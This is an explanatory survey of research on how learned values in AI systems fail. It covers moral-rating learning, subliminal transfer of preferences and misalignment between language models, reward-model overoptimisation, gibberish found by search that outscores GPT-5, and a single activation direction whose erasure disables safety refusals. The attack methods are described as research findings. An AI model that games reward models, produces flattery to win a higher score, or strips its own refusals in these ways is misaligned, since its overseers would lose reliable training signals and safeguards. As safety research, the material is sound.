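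The example supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. The observer had a more accurate map than Alice and needed to work out what hers looked like, not adopt it. A machine might therefore model human concepts well while using quite different ones itself. The argument is also about learning values from behaviour, and in it, knowing people's concepts is necessary but not sufficient for getting those values right.

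If the requirement is not met, the observer ends up with a substitute standard. The observer would then keep buying Alice fast food, competently and consistently, with no attacker involved.

### Learning moral ratings

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether judging similarity as people do helps an agent learn what people think is right. They wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. Twenty people rated how ethical each action was from 0 to 100, and others rated how similar each pair of actions was.

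The agent received a fixed table of similarities and had to learn the moral ratings by trial and error. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of ten actions and received that action's average rating, with a little noise. It learned from 25 of the actions and then, without further feedback, chose among the other 25 for another 1,000 steps. Wynn and colleagues counted any choice with a rating below 50 as bad. As a control, they used a similarity table and a reward based only on the length of each description.

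| Similarity table | Reward | Bad choices while learning | Bad choices among new actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Morality | 38 | 18 |
| Length | Morality | 594 | 438 |
| Human | Length | 72 | 476 |
| Length | Length | 31 | 531 |

The third row suggests that much of the gap between 38 and 594 has little to do with morality. With the human table, the agent also made few bad choices while learning to prefer long descriptions. To learn about 25 actions, an agent mostly needs to tell them apart, which it can't do well if it knows only their lengths. The new actions are a better test. On those, the human table helped greatly with morality and hardly at all with length, as one would expect if it carries morally relevant information. The length table is a weak comparison, though, since it failed on new actions even when length was the reward.

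Wynn and colleagues also used similarity tables from 20 language models, whose correlation with the human table ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. Agents with more human-like tables earned higher moral ratings, with a correlation of 0.36 during learning and 0.63 on new actions. They made fewer bad choices among the new actions (−0.69) but slightly more during learning (+0.14). The extra bad choices were mild, rated just below 50, and the agents made far fewer seriously bad ones. The results were broadly similar for most of nine other ratings, including honesty, fairness and loyalty.

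Wynn and colleagues tested speed of learning in over 2,300 simulations, corrupting a perfect similarity table by varying amounts. The more accurate the table, the sooner the agent chose the best available action five times in a row. Correlations between the table's accuracy and learning time ranged from −0.61 to −0.74 across three learning methods. But the perfect table was computed directly from the moral scores, so it already contained much of what the agent had to learn. Human similarity ratings may also contain some of this information, though less of it, because people may call two actions similar partly because both are wrong.

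### What an adversarial test would add

An agent of this kind judges a new action by its similarity to actions it already knows. In a simple case that Wynn and colleagues work out, the agent knows two actions with ratings $y_1$ and $y_2$, measured from a neutral point. If their similarity to each other is $s$ and the new action's similarity to each of them is $c$, the predicted rating is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{c\,(y_1 + y_2)}{1 + s}.$$

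Suppose both known actions are thefts with ratings of −30, and $s$ is 0.2. A new theft with $c = 0.6$ gets the correct rating of −30. If someone rewords the description so that $c$ falls to −0.1, the rating becomes +5, and the agent treats the theft as mildly good. This would be a disturbed standard, because the agent no longer recognises the new action as a theft, though it still rates the known thefts correctly.

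Wynn and colleagues' agents could not fail in this way, because their similarity tables were fixed and they chose only from short lists of ordinary actions. A deployed system would have to compute similarities from text. To test such a system properly, researchers would fine-tune a text model on human similarity judgements, teach it moral ratings, and then search for rewordings that raise the system's ratings but leave people's judgements unchanged. They would also search for the actions that the system rates highest and ask people to rate those. Running both searches with and without adversarial training would show which kind of training matters.

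Wynn and colleagues did not run such a test. The experiment with explicit pictures comes close, since it also relied on similarity to known cases to judge new ones. Its similarity measure, which was trained on human judgements, failed almost completely under attack. Text may behave differently, because an attacker can't make arbitrarily small changes to words. But the result gives no reason to expect human-like similarities alone to protect a learned value from a search for its mistakes.

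## Preferences passed between language models through unrelated data

A language model can acquire a preference from training data that has no visible connection to it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, a "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers began to name owls as its favourite animal. As in the mislabelled-image experiment, the student learns from a signal that people cannot see, but here it learns a preference, which is a little closer to a value than the ability to recognise cats.

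### The experiment

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment as follows.

1. Give a language model a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's message, telling it that it loves a certain animal. This is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers, and collect 30,000 answers.
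3. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Train a student on these answers. It starts as a copy of the teacher's model, without the instruction.
5. Train a control student in the same way on numbers from the model without the instruction.
6. Ask both students neutral questions, such as what their favourite animal is.

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4.1, student models mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. In another version, the student of a misaligned teacher also produced harmful outputs, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

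In the reproduction, the effect was clear in Qwen2.5-7B, smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. When politicians replaced animals, Qwen's control student named Trump in about 0.06% of answers, while the student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred Trump named him in about 78%. For some animals the effect reversed, and Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that preferred those animals. A simple classifier could hardly tell a teacher's numbers from the control numbers, scoring 0.53 where guessing gives 0.5.

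### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain the effect. Suppose the teacher starts with weights $\theta_0$ and acquires its trait through a small change $\Delta$ to them. On an unrelated input, its outputs then change by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ gives the effect of each weight on each output. A student also starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ towards the teacher's outputs. With a squared-error loss, its weights change by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, and the overlap of this change with the teacher's is

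$$\Delta^\top(\eta J^\top J\Delta) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's trait, and it moves towards that trait whenever the outputs reflect the change at all. This holds regardless of the input's content.

Suppose a teacher and a student each have two weights, $a$, which sets the preference for owls, and $b$. When either model writes numbers, its output is $0.6a + 0.8b$. Raising the teacher's $a$ by 1 raises its output by 0.6. A student that matches this rise in one gradient step changes its weights by $0.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48)$, so its preference for owls rises by 0.36. If the student's output were instead $-0.8a + 0.6b$, matching the same rise would change its weights by $(-0.48, 0.36)$, and its preference for owls would fall.

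*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the student's first step, and that later steps may drift off course if the teacher has moved far from the starting point.

An experiment with handwritten digits shows that the effect can survive many training steps. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies a network with ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns from labelled digits. The student learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise, yet it classifies digits far better than chance if it started with the same weights as the teacher. In Wallace's experiment, mislabelled clothing taught a new network to recognise digits. That case differs because the label "8" means the same thing in every digit classifier, while the extra outputs get their meaning only from one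 network's weights.

### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student were the same model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) examined in what sense the two must be the same, using families of small models that differ in only one or two respects. They counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student. The last column gives the median rise in that probability for those students, each compared with its own matched control.

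| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these counts are well above chance, so transfer does not require shared starting weights. But it is usually far weaker without them, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it harmed the students' general language ability.

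In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in larger models. They trained two students, one Qwen and one Llama, on the same one million sequences of numbers, written by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

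Preferences pass between models more easily when the data can carry some meaning. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions, and its preference can pass to students from other model families even after a filter has removed every answer that refers to the preference. Feng and colleagues examined such data from a teacher that preferred Catholicism. About one answer in 200 contained a word related to Catholicism, such as "grace" or "reverence". When they made new data with a stricter filter, a student trained on it named Catholicism about half as often.

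Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of on the numbers it wrote. Preferences then passed between different models about as well as within one model, but those probabilities include the probabilities of animal names. When they left out the animal names in a related version of the training, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

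### What carries the preference

An early explanation was that certain words and numbers become entangled. Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, found that raising a model's probability of saying "owl" also raises its probability of saying certain numbers, such as "087". Training a model on those numbers might then raise its probability of saying "owl". Schrodi and colleagues later removed the entangled numbers from the training data, and the preference still passed to the model trained on it.

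They traced it instead to "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Leaving these positions out of training mostly removed the effect, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) estimates that in data from a teacher that prefers owls, five tokens per sequence carry about 67% of the preference signal.

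This locates the signal but doesn't explain how a number can affect a liking for owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the teacher's instruction works roughly like adding a fixed vector to the model's activations, and that the student learns to add a similar one. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, almost all of the effect disappeared. When they undid the student's change along its own vector, more than half of the preference disappeared. On this account, the vector makes the model favour owls, which would mean the same in any model, and also shifts the model's numbers in ways peculiar to that model. The filter removes all signs of the owl preference, but the student can still recover the vector from the shifted numbers.

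In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested more directly whether accidental connections are responsible. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the numbers carried real associations, the noise should have weakened the effect, but the effect became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This is good evidence for accidental connections but not decisive, because noise might also make a model's preferences easier to change.

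The connections may not be completely random. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) looked at 30 colour preferences and found strong transfer within clusters of similar ones. This is compatible with Blank and colleagues' account if similar preferences have similar vectors.

Whether the effect appears depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with LoRA, a lightweight method that restricts training to a few directions of change in each weight matrix. Feng and colleagues showed that it can also appear without LoRA when there is more data. With 25,800 number sequences, a student restricted to one direction named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for an unrestricted student, but with 500,000 sequences the unrestricted student also acquired a strong preference. They suggest that the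 preference is a simple change to the model, which training tends to produce when the individual sequences are hard to memorise.

### Comparison with the mislabelled images

The blog post *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025) suggests that subliminal learning and adversarial examples may both come from features that share directions, and Nief and colleagues cite work on adversarial examples as related research. The step-by-step comparison below is an inference from the two sets of experiments, not a reported result of either.

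| | Mislabelled images | Number sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the signal | A search for changes that fool a trained network | A teacher's ordinary answers |
| What a person sees | A cat labelled "deer" | Random-looking numbers |
| New model's starting weights | Random | Same as the teacher's |
| Test | Correct labels on ordinary pictures | Questions about favourites |
| Success with a different network | Usually strong | Usually weak |

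The fixed-target images also have a parallel in text. Their visible content pointed to the wrong class, but the new network still learned the right one. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers faithfully paraphrased passages, some of which contradicted the teacher's preference. Students' preference for dolphins rose about as much after training on contradictory passages (+18.1 percentage points) as on unrelated ones (+19.1).

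The last row of the table matters most for the dispute over bugs and features. Hadley and Gultepe give the example of a model that writes more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. Any model trained on similar text could learn to associate nines with cats, because that pattern would come from human text. If only copies of the teacher's model respond to the teacher's numbers, the link between cats and those numbers probably lies in that model's weights. In the two-weight example, both models could have the same preference for owls and have learned from the same text, yet the same numbers would push them in opposite directions.

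A failed transfer is only informative if the student can learn this way at all. Ministral hardly responded even to its own numbers, and Tang and colleagues found that some versions of a model are good teachers but poor students. An inability to learn this way probably doesn't explain Llama's weak result, since Hadley and Gultepe's Llama students named the target animal almost 100% of the time after training on numbers from a Llama teacher.

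The tests also measure success differently. The image networks had to match correct labels, which exist independently of any network, while the students only had to match their teacher. Even perfect transfer would therefore show only that the models share a link between owls and certain numbers, not that the numbers contain any true information about owls.

Preferences passed through numbers thus seem to depend mostly on arbitrary details of one network, and slightly on features that different networks share. This is closest to interference among the three diagnoses, because the preference shares weights with unrelated behaviour. A developer could inspect every training example, find nothing objectionable, and still change the model's preferences by training on them.

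### How much this says about values

Unlike an adversarial example, subliminal learning changes the model's weights, so the student has the new preference on ordinary questions. This is evidence that further training can disturb a preference by accident, but not that a finished model would misjudge an input altered to fool it.

A stated liking for an animal is also a weak proxy for a value. Nief and colleagues found that students of a teacher that preferred wolves often named "wolverine" as their favourite, which suggests a push towards certain words more than a liking for wolves. The preference can also depend on the exact prompt. One of their students named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in its training and in 12.9% without it. However, Blank and colleagues report that students with a preference for cats never name the cat as their least favourite animal, so the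 change does more than make one word more likely.

More complex attitudes seem harder to pass on. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the standard method failed to transfer the statement "AI is superior to humans", and that even simple preferences transferred meaningfully in only one of four models. The misalignment of Cloud and colleagues' teacher more closely resembles a bad value, because harmfulness can affect answers on many subjects. But this kind of training can disrupt a model more generally. In the reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues, the share of Qwen's answers that properly named an animal fell from about 99% to about 50% after training on an animal-loving teacher's numbers. A student's harmful answers could therefore come partly from weakened safeguards rather than from a harmful standard copied from its teacher.

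## Reward models that score gibberish above good answers

A reward model is much closer to a learned value than a liking for owls is, because it only ranks answers by how much people should approve of them, and developers train language models to produce answers it ranks highly. The best public reward models do well on ordinary answers, but searches have found gibberish that they score above good answers. How much this matters depends on whether many reward models share these errors and on which errors ordinary training would find.

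### Learning scores from comparisons

To build a reward model, a developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt and asks people which one is better. The model, usually a language model with an added output for the score, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that people prefer the first answer:

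$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 points means 95%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. A pair has a loss of 0.31 if the preferred answer leads by 1 point, and 1.31 if it trails by 1 point.

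A reward model's training loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues note in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). The loss also depends only on answers that people have compared. Those are normally readable attempts at the task, so the data hardly constrain the score gibberish gets.

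### Where more optimisation makes answers worse

Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers score higher. Both methods move the answers away from those of the original model. The usual measure of this drift is the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely an answer has become, averaged over the answers the new model gives. For best-of-$n$ it is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for 16 answers.

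Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this affects quality. They needed too many measurements to pay for human labels, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. They used its choices to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, optimised a language model against each of these, and scored the results with the large model. The large model's score, which they call the gold score, first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

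$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods.

Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$. The gold score peaks at 1.00 when $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 147 answers. Choosing from only 16 answers gives a gold score of 0.90, and choosing from 60,000 gives 0.66. Someone who saw only the small model's scores would think that the 60,000 had produced the best answer. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

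Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they allowed more optimisation before the gold score began to fall. In the example, halving $\beta$ would move the peak from $d = 2$ to $d = 4$ and double its height. More comparison data also helped. The size of the language model under training made surprisingly little difference. A larger model started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

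One of their example prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer that the small model scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", and its highest out of 100 was about a tornado. The gold model, which stands in for human judgement, scored these 0.48 and −0.34. But it scored the small model's top answer out of 30,000, which was about potholes, at 0.55, above the right answer. The curves measure how far the small model's scores depart from the gold model's, so any error that the two share counts as quality.

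Random error in the scores can't by itself explain the decline. If the small model's score were the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise were normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point in the small model's score would mean half a point of real quality on average, and quality would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the training data. In their example, if longer answers are always better in the data, the model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

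The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Some methods train a language model directly on human comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for length did not eliminate the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

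### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched for answers that would score highly, whether or not they were readable. Their main target was a reward model built on Llama that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning, using the target's scores as the reward, and scrambled its output so that the search covered strings no language model would normally write. They tried two ways of scrambling, and repeated the attack on a reward model built on Qwen. For each of 100 prompts, they compared eight gibberish answers with one by GPT-5.

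| Answers | Llama-based: mean score | Llama-based: share above GPT-5 | Qwen-based: mean score | Qwen-based: share above GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish, first scrambling | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, second scrambling | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

A lead of 26.3 points over GPT-5, taken literally, means people would prefer the gibberish with odds of more than 200 billion to one. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. A jumble of repeated programming terms and fragments of several languages scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

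These reward models do not reward nonsense in general, since random tokens scored far below real answers. The scrambled answers also started out badly, at −18.15 on average for the second scrambling of the Llama attack, and only training raised them to +43.78. (Zhang and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues as finding that over-optimisation gets worse with larger reward models and more data. The original paper reports the opposite.)

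In one of the attacks, cutting the gibberish from 2,048 tokens to 1,792 reduced its mean score from above 30 to about 7. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the high score depends on length. But the cut also removed the ending, and the reward model scored only complete answers during the search, so the ending may matter more than the length.

The gibberish that got high scores from the Llama-based model looked different from the gibberish that got high scores from the Qwen-based one. This difference doesn't show that the gibberish works on only one model, because the two ways of scrambling also led to different gibberish for the same model. Finding out would require scoring each model's gibberish with the other model, and Zhang and colleagues report no such test.

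### Searching for disagreement

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, made a second reward model part of the search. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write answers that maximise

$$r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y),$$

where $r_1$ is the target's score, $r_2$ is the other model's score and $\lambda$ is usually above 1. The target's score must also stay above its average for ordinary answers. When two reward models disagree sharply, at least one of them is wrong, and the method bets that it is the target.

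Small disagreements are not informative. In a test with a gold score, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on answers found by the search.

The search found a different flaw in each of three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the adversarial answer above an ordinary answer that a judge preferred.

| Target | Bad answers with high scores | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 | Success, Llama 405B |
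|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | Repeat the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Have gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | Lack punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Llama 405B identified far fewer of the Llama-based reward model's errors than people did. A judge from the same family may share the reward model's flaws, which would be a problem for developers who use language models to check reward models. The gap could also exist because Llama 405B changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, which counted as a failed attack.

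Attacks involving the 27B model transferred weakly, and those on the two Nemotron models did not transfer to each other at all. The search selects for errors that another model does not make, so these results are only weak evidence that the errors are accidents of individual models. Nakkiran built non-transferring adversarial images in much the same way, by penalising perturbations that fooled other networks. Both methods show that model-specific errors exist, but not how common they are.

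To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better than an adversarial one, and retrained it from scratch. After two rounds, the same attack no longer worked. A language model trained against the repaired reward model stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as usual. In their synthetic test, its peak quality rose only a little. The process took about three times as much computation as standard training, and adding more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike. The search would also miss any error that both reward models make.

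Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, searched for a reward model's errors without using a second reward model. They steered a language model that gives good answers towards answers the reward model scored badly, and a language model trained on reversed preferences towards answers the reward model scored well. They did this for 5% of the training pairs and retrained on the errors they found. The new reward models performed better on average against padding, repetition and misspelled harmful words, although the search had not targeted those changes. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by 0.6 points on one dataset and 1.7 on another. Since retraining also helped with changes the search had not targeted, at least some of the errors probably had a common cause.

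### Errors that many reward models share

If the errors come from reward models relying on features of the training data, those features should predict human approval in that data, and many reward models should rely on them. Length, formatting, jargon and flattery are the obvious candidates.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to add one trait at a time, such as padding or flattery, while changing little else. On these pairs, more of the trait correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices, but at −0.12 with people's choices. Models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

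Jargon comes closest to a non-robust feature. When only one of two answers in the training data used jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time, so jargon weakly predicted approval. On the rewritten pairs, where jargon no longer came with better content, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Lists are a less clear case. People chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time in the training data, and the reward models disagreed with people in only about 15% of the rewritten pairs for lists, so the preference for lists seems to be mostly a human one.

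The evidence on flattery is even less clear. People chose the more flattering answer about half the time, and so did the reward models. But Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude, which Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges, chose it 75 to 85% of the time. The four reward models all learned from the same data, which could explain their shared errors. But the judges also favoured vague answers far more than people did, so that data is less likely to be the full explanation.

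Length and flattery may be connected. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training against flattery also shortened answers from 347 to 178 tokens, and that training against length reduced flattery from 72.4% to 42.1%. Transfer to and from cheating on coding tasks was weaker. A reward model might treat both length and flattery as signs of a helpful answer, although a short answer also has less room for flattery.

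Averaging the scores of several reward models (an ensemble) should cancel errors that only one of them makes. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, and made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary data. They used one reward model to pick the best of $n$ answers and had the others score its choices. Reward models built on a different language model gave these choices much lower scores than reward models built on the same one. Many errors therefore seem to arise in pretraining, and every reward model built on the same language model inherits them. This resembles subliminal learning, which is also much stronger between models with the same starting weights.

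The ensembles' results fit this explanation. On average, summaries picked by a single reward model beat the original model's summaries 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five reward models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble of five from different runs raised it to 90%.

But Eisenstein and colleagues also found errors that no ensemble removed. About 8% of the answers in the human data for a helpful assistant used lists, but after training against an ensemble, about 50% of the model's answers did. Three of the ensemble's five reward models had the same effect on their own, which was evidently enough to shift the average. Summaries doubled in length, but when the goal was factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. People had slightly preferred longer summaries in the training data, so optimisation seems to have pushed a useful feature far beyond the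 range where it had been useful.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why averaging has a limit. Suppose that each reward model's error is the sum of a shared part $c$ and an independent part $u$ of its own. The average of $J$ models then has error variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

If the shared error $c$ and the independent error $u$ each have variance 0.5, a single model has an error variance of 1. Averaging four models lowers it to 0.625, the same as averaging $1/0.625 = 1.6$ models with fully independent errors, and adding more models can't lower it below 0.5. Disagreement between the models depends only on $u$, so it can't be used to detect $c$. Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic based only on the models' scores can identify the shared error, because the same scores would result if the answers really were that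 good.

In a small test with real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that four models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because they measured the errors against another reward model, and any noise in that model looks exactly like an error shared by all four.

Reward models can differ greatly and still share some errors. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Christian, Kirk and colleagues had ten leading reward models score every possible one-token answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. The rankings differed sharply, even between models from the same developer. But the models tended to overrate common words and underrate mentions of certain groups of people, such as "Jews" and "Black people". The researchers suggest that the second bias is a side effect of training against harmful answers.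 If so, the models have learned to penalise words that often appear near harmful content, as a proxy for harm.

High scores for jargon and padding also suggest that the reward model learned a substitute standard, but high scores for gibberish are harder to explain. Many tokens might each add a little to the score through interference between features, or the score might be arbitrary on text so unlike the training data. Repeating the relabelling experiment with gibberish as the preferred answers could show whether it contains any real signs of quality.

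### Whether a penalty for drift is enough

Developers can reply that ordinary training would never reach the gibberish, because they usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the original language model $\pi_0$. Training then looks for a model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \kappa\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The ideal solution gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\kappa}$. With $\kappa = 0.1$, a lead of 26.3 points multiplies the gibberish's chances relative to a good answer by $e^{263}$. But if the original model gives each of the gibberish's 2,048 tokens a one-in-ten chance, the whole string starts with a probability of about $e^{-4700}$. A good answer of a few hundred tokens starts with a far higher probability, so the penalty easily outweighs the gibberish's higher reward. Zhang and colleagues switched the penalty off for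 their attack, so their results do not count against this reply.

The penalty does much less to prevent padding and flattery, because the original model already produces them. If one answer in ten flatters the user and the reward model always ranks flattering answers first, choosing the best of 16 answers gives a flattering one 81% of the time, with a KL divergence from the original model of at most 1.8.

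Experiments with penalties are not encouraging either. In Gao and colleagues' tests, a penalty only had the effect of stopping training earlier. The gold score at a given KL divergence was no better than without a penalty, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Eisenstein and colleagues used a penalty in all their reinforcement learning and still got the lists and the long summaries. They also point out that developers want the language model to move away from the original wherever that brings a real improvement.

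A more recent study by Bukharin and colleagues gives an indication of what ordinary training finds. As a comparison for Adv-RM, they trained a language model on their standard objective, which includes the penalty, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. When humans judged its answers, only 18 to 24% worked as attacks on the three large reward models. In the synthetic test, such answers were often still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

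The image results suggested that a heavier search would exploit fewer quirks of a single model and more patterns that models share. For reward models, the range of answers the search can reach seems to matter at least as much. Zhang and colleagues searched hard among unreadable strings and found gibberish that scored highly. Training that stays close to the original model mostly exploits formatting and length instead. Many reward models overrate these features, so checking the answers with a second reward model may not reveal the problem.

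Developers can also collect new comparisons as the answers drift, and refit the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into $k$ such rounds raises the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$. In practice, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), refreshing the reward model reduces over-optimisation only with particular choices about how to update it and which data to carry over. New comparisons could correct the reward model's bias towards jargon, because people reject jargon once it no longer comes with better content, but they would not correct people's own errors. For example, Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

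## The refusal direction and what it shows about safety training

Refusing to help with something harmful looks more like acting on a value than any other behaviour that training gives a language model. In many open models, researchers can turn most refusals off or on by changing the activations along a single direction. A model could understand harm well even if that understanding affects its replies only through this one direction, so the ease of turning refusals off doesn't show that the values behind them are equally fragile.

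### Measuring the direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded a model's activations at the tokens between the end of the user's request and the start of the reply. These tokens only mark whose turn it is, so they are the same for every request. At each layer and token, the researchers averaged the activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

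$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

If a model had only three activations, with averages of (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) for harmful requests and (0.4, 0.5, 0.8) for harmless ones, the refusal direction would be the difference between them, (1.6, 0, 0.2). Almost all of the difference is in the first activation, so a new request with a high first activation resembles the harmful ones.

This gives one candidate direction per layer and token. For each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests while changing the model's other behaviour least. The models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests when this direction was erased, and they refused harmless ones when it was added. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could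 be dangerous.

A single direction is enough to control most refusals, but there may be others that do the same. It is also unclear whether this direction represents the harmfulness of a request or the model's refusal of it. The calculation compares harmful requests with harmless ones, and the models refused nearly all of the harmful ones, so it can't separate the two.

### One direction or several

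Wollschläger and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, they found cones with up to five dimensions. Each cone contains every combination of a few basic directions with no negative weights, and directions sampled at random from inside the cones also controlled refusal. The basic directions are at right angles, but Asif and Amiri point out in *RefusalGuard* (2026) that this does not make them independent, because changing one can still affect what the model later computes along another.

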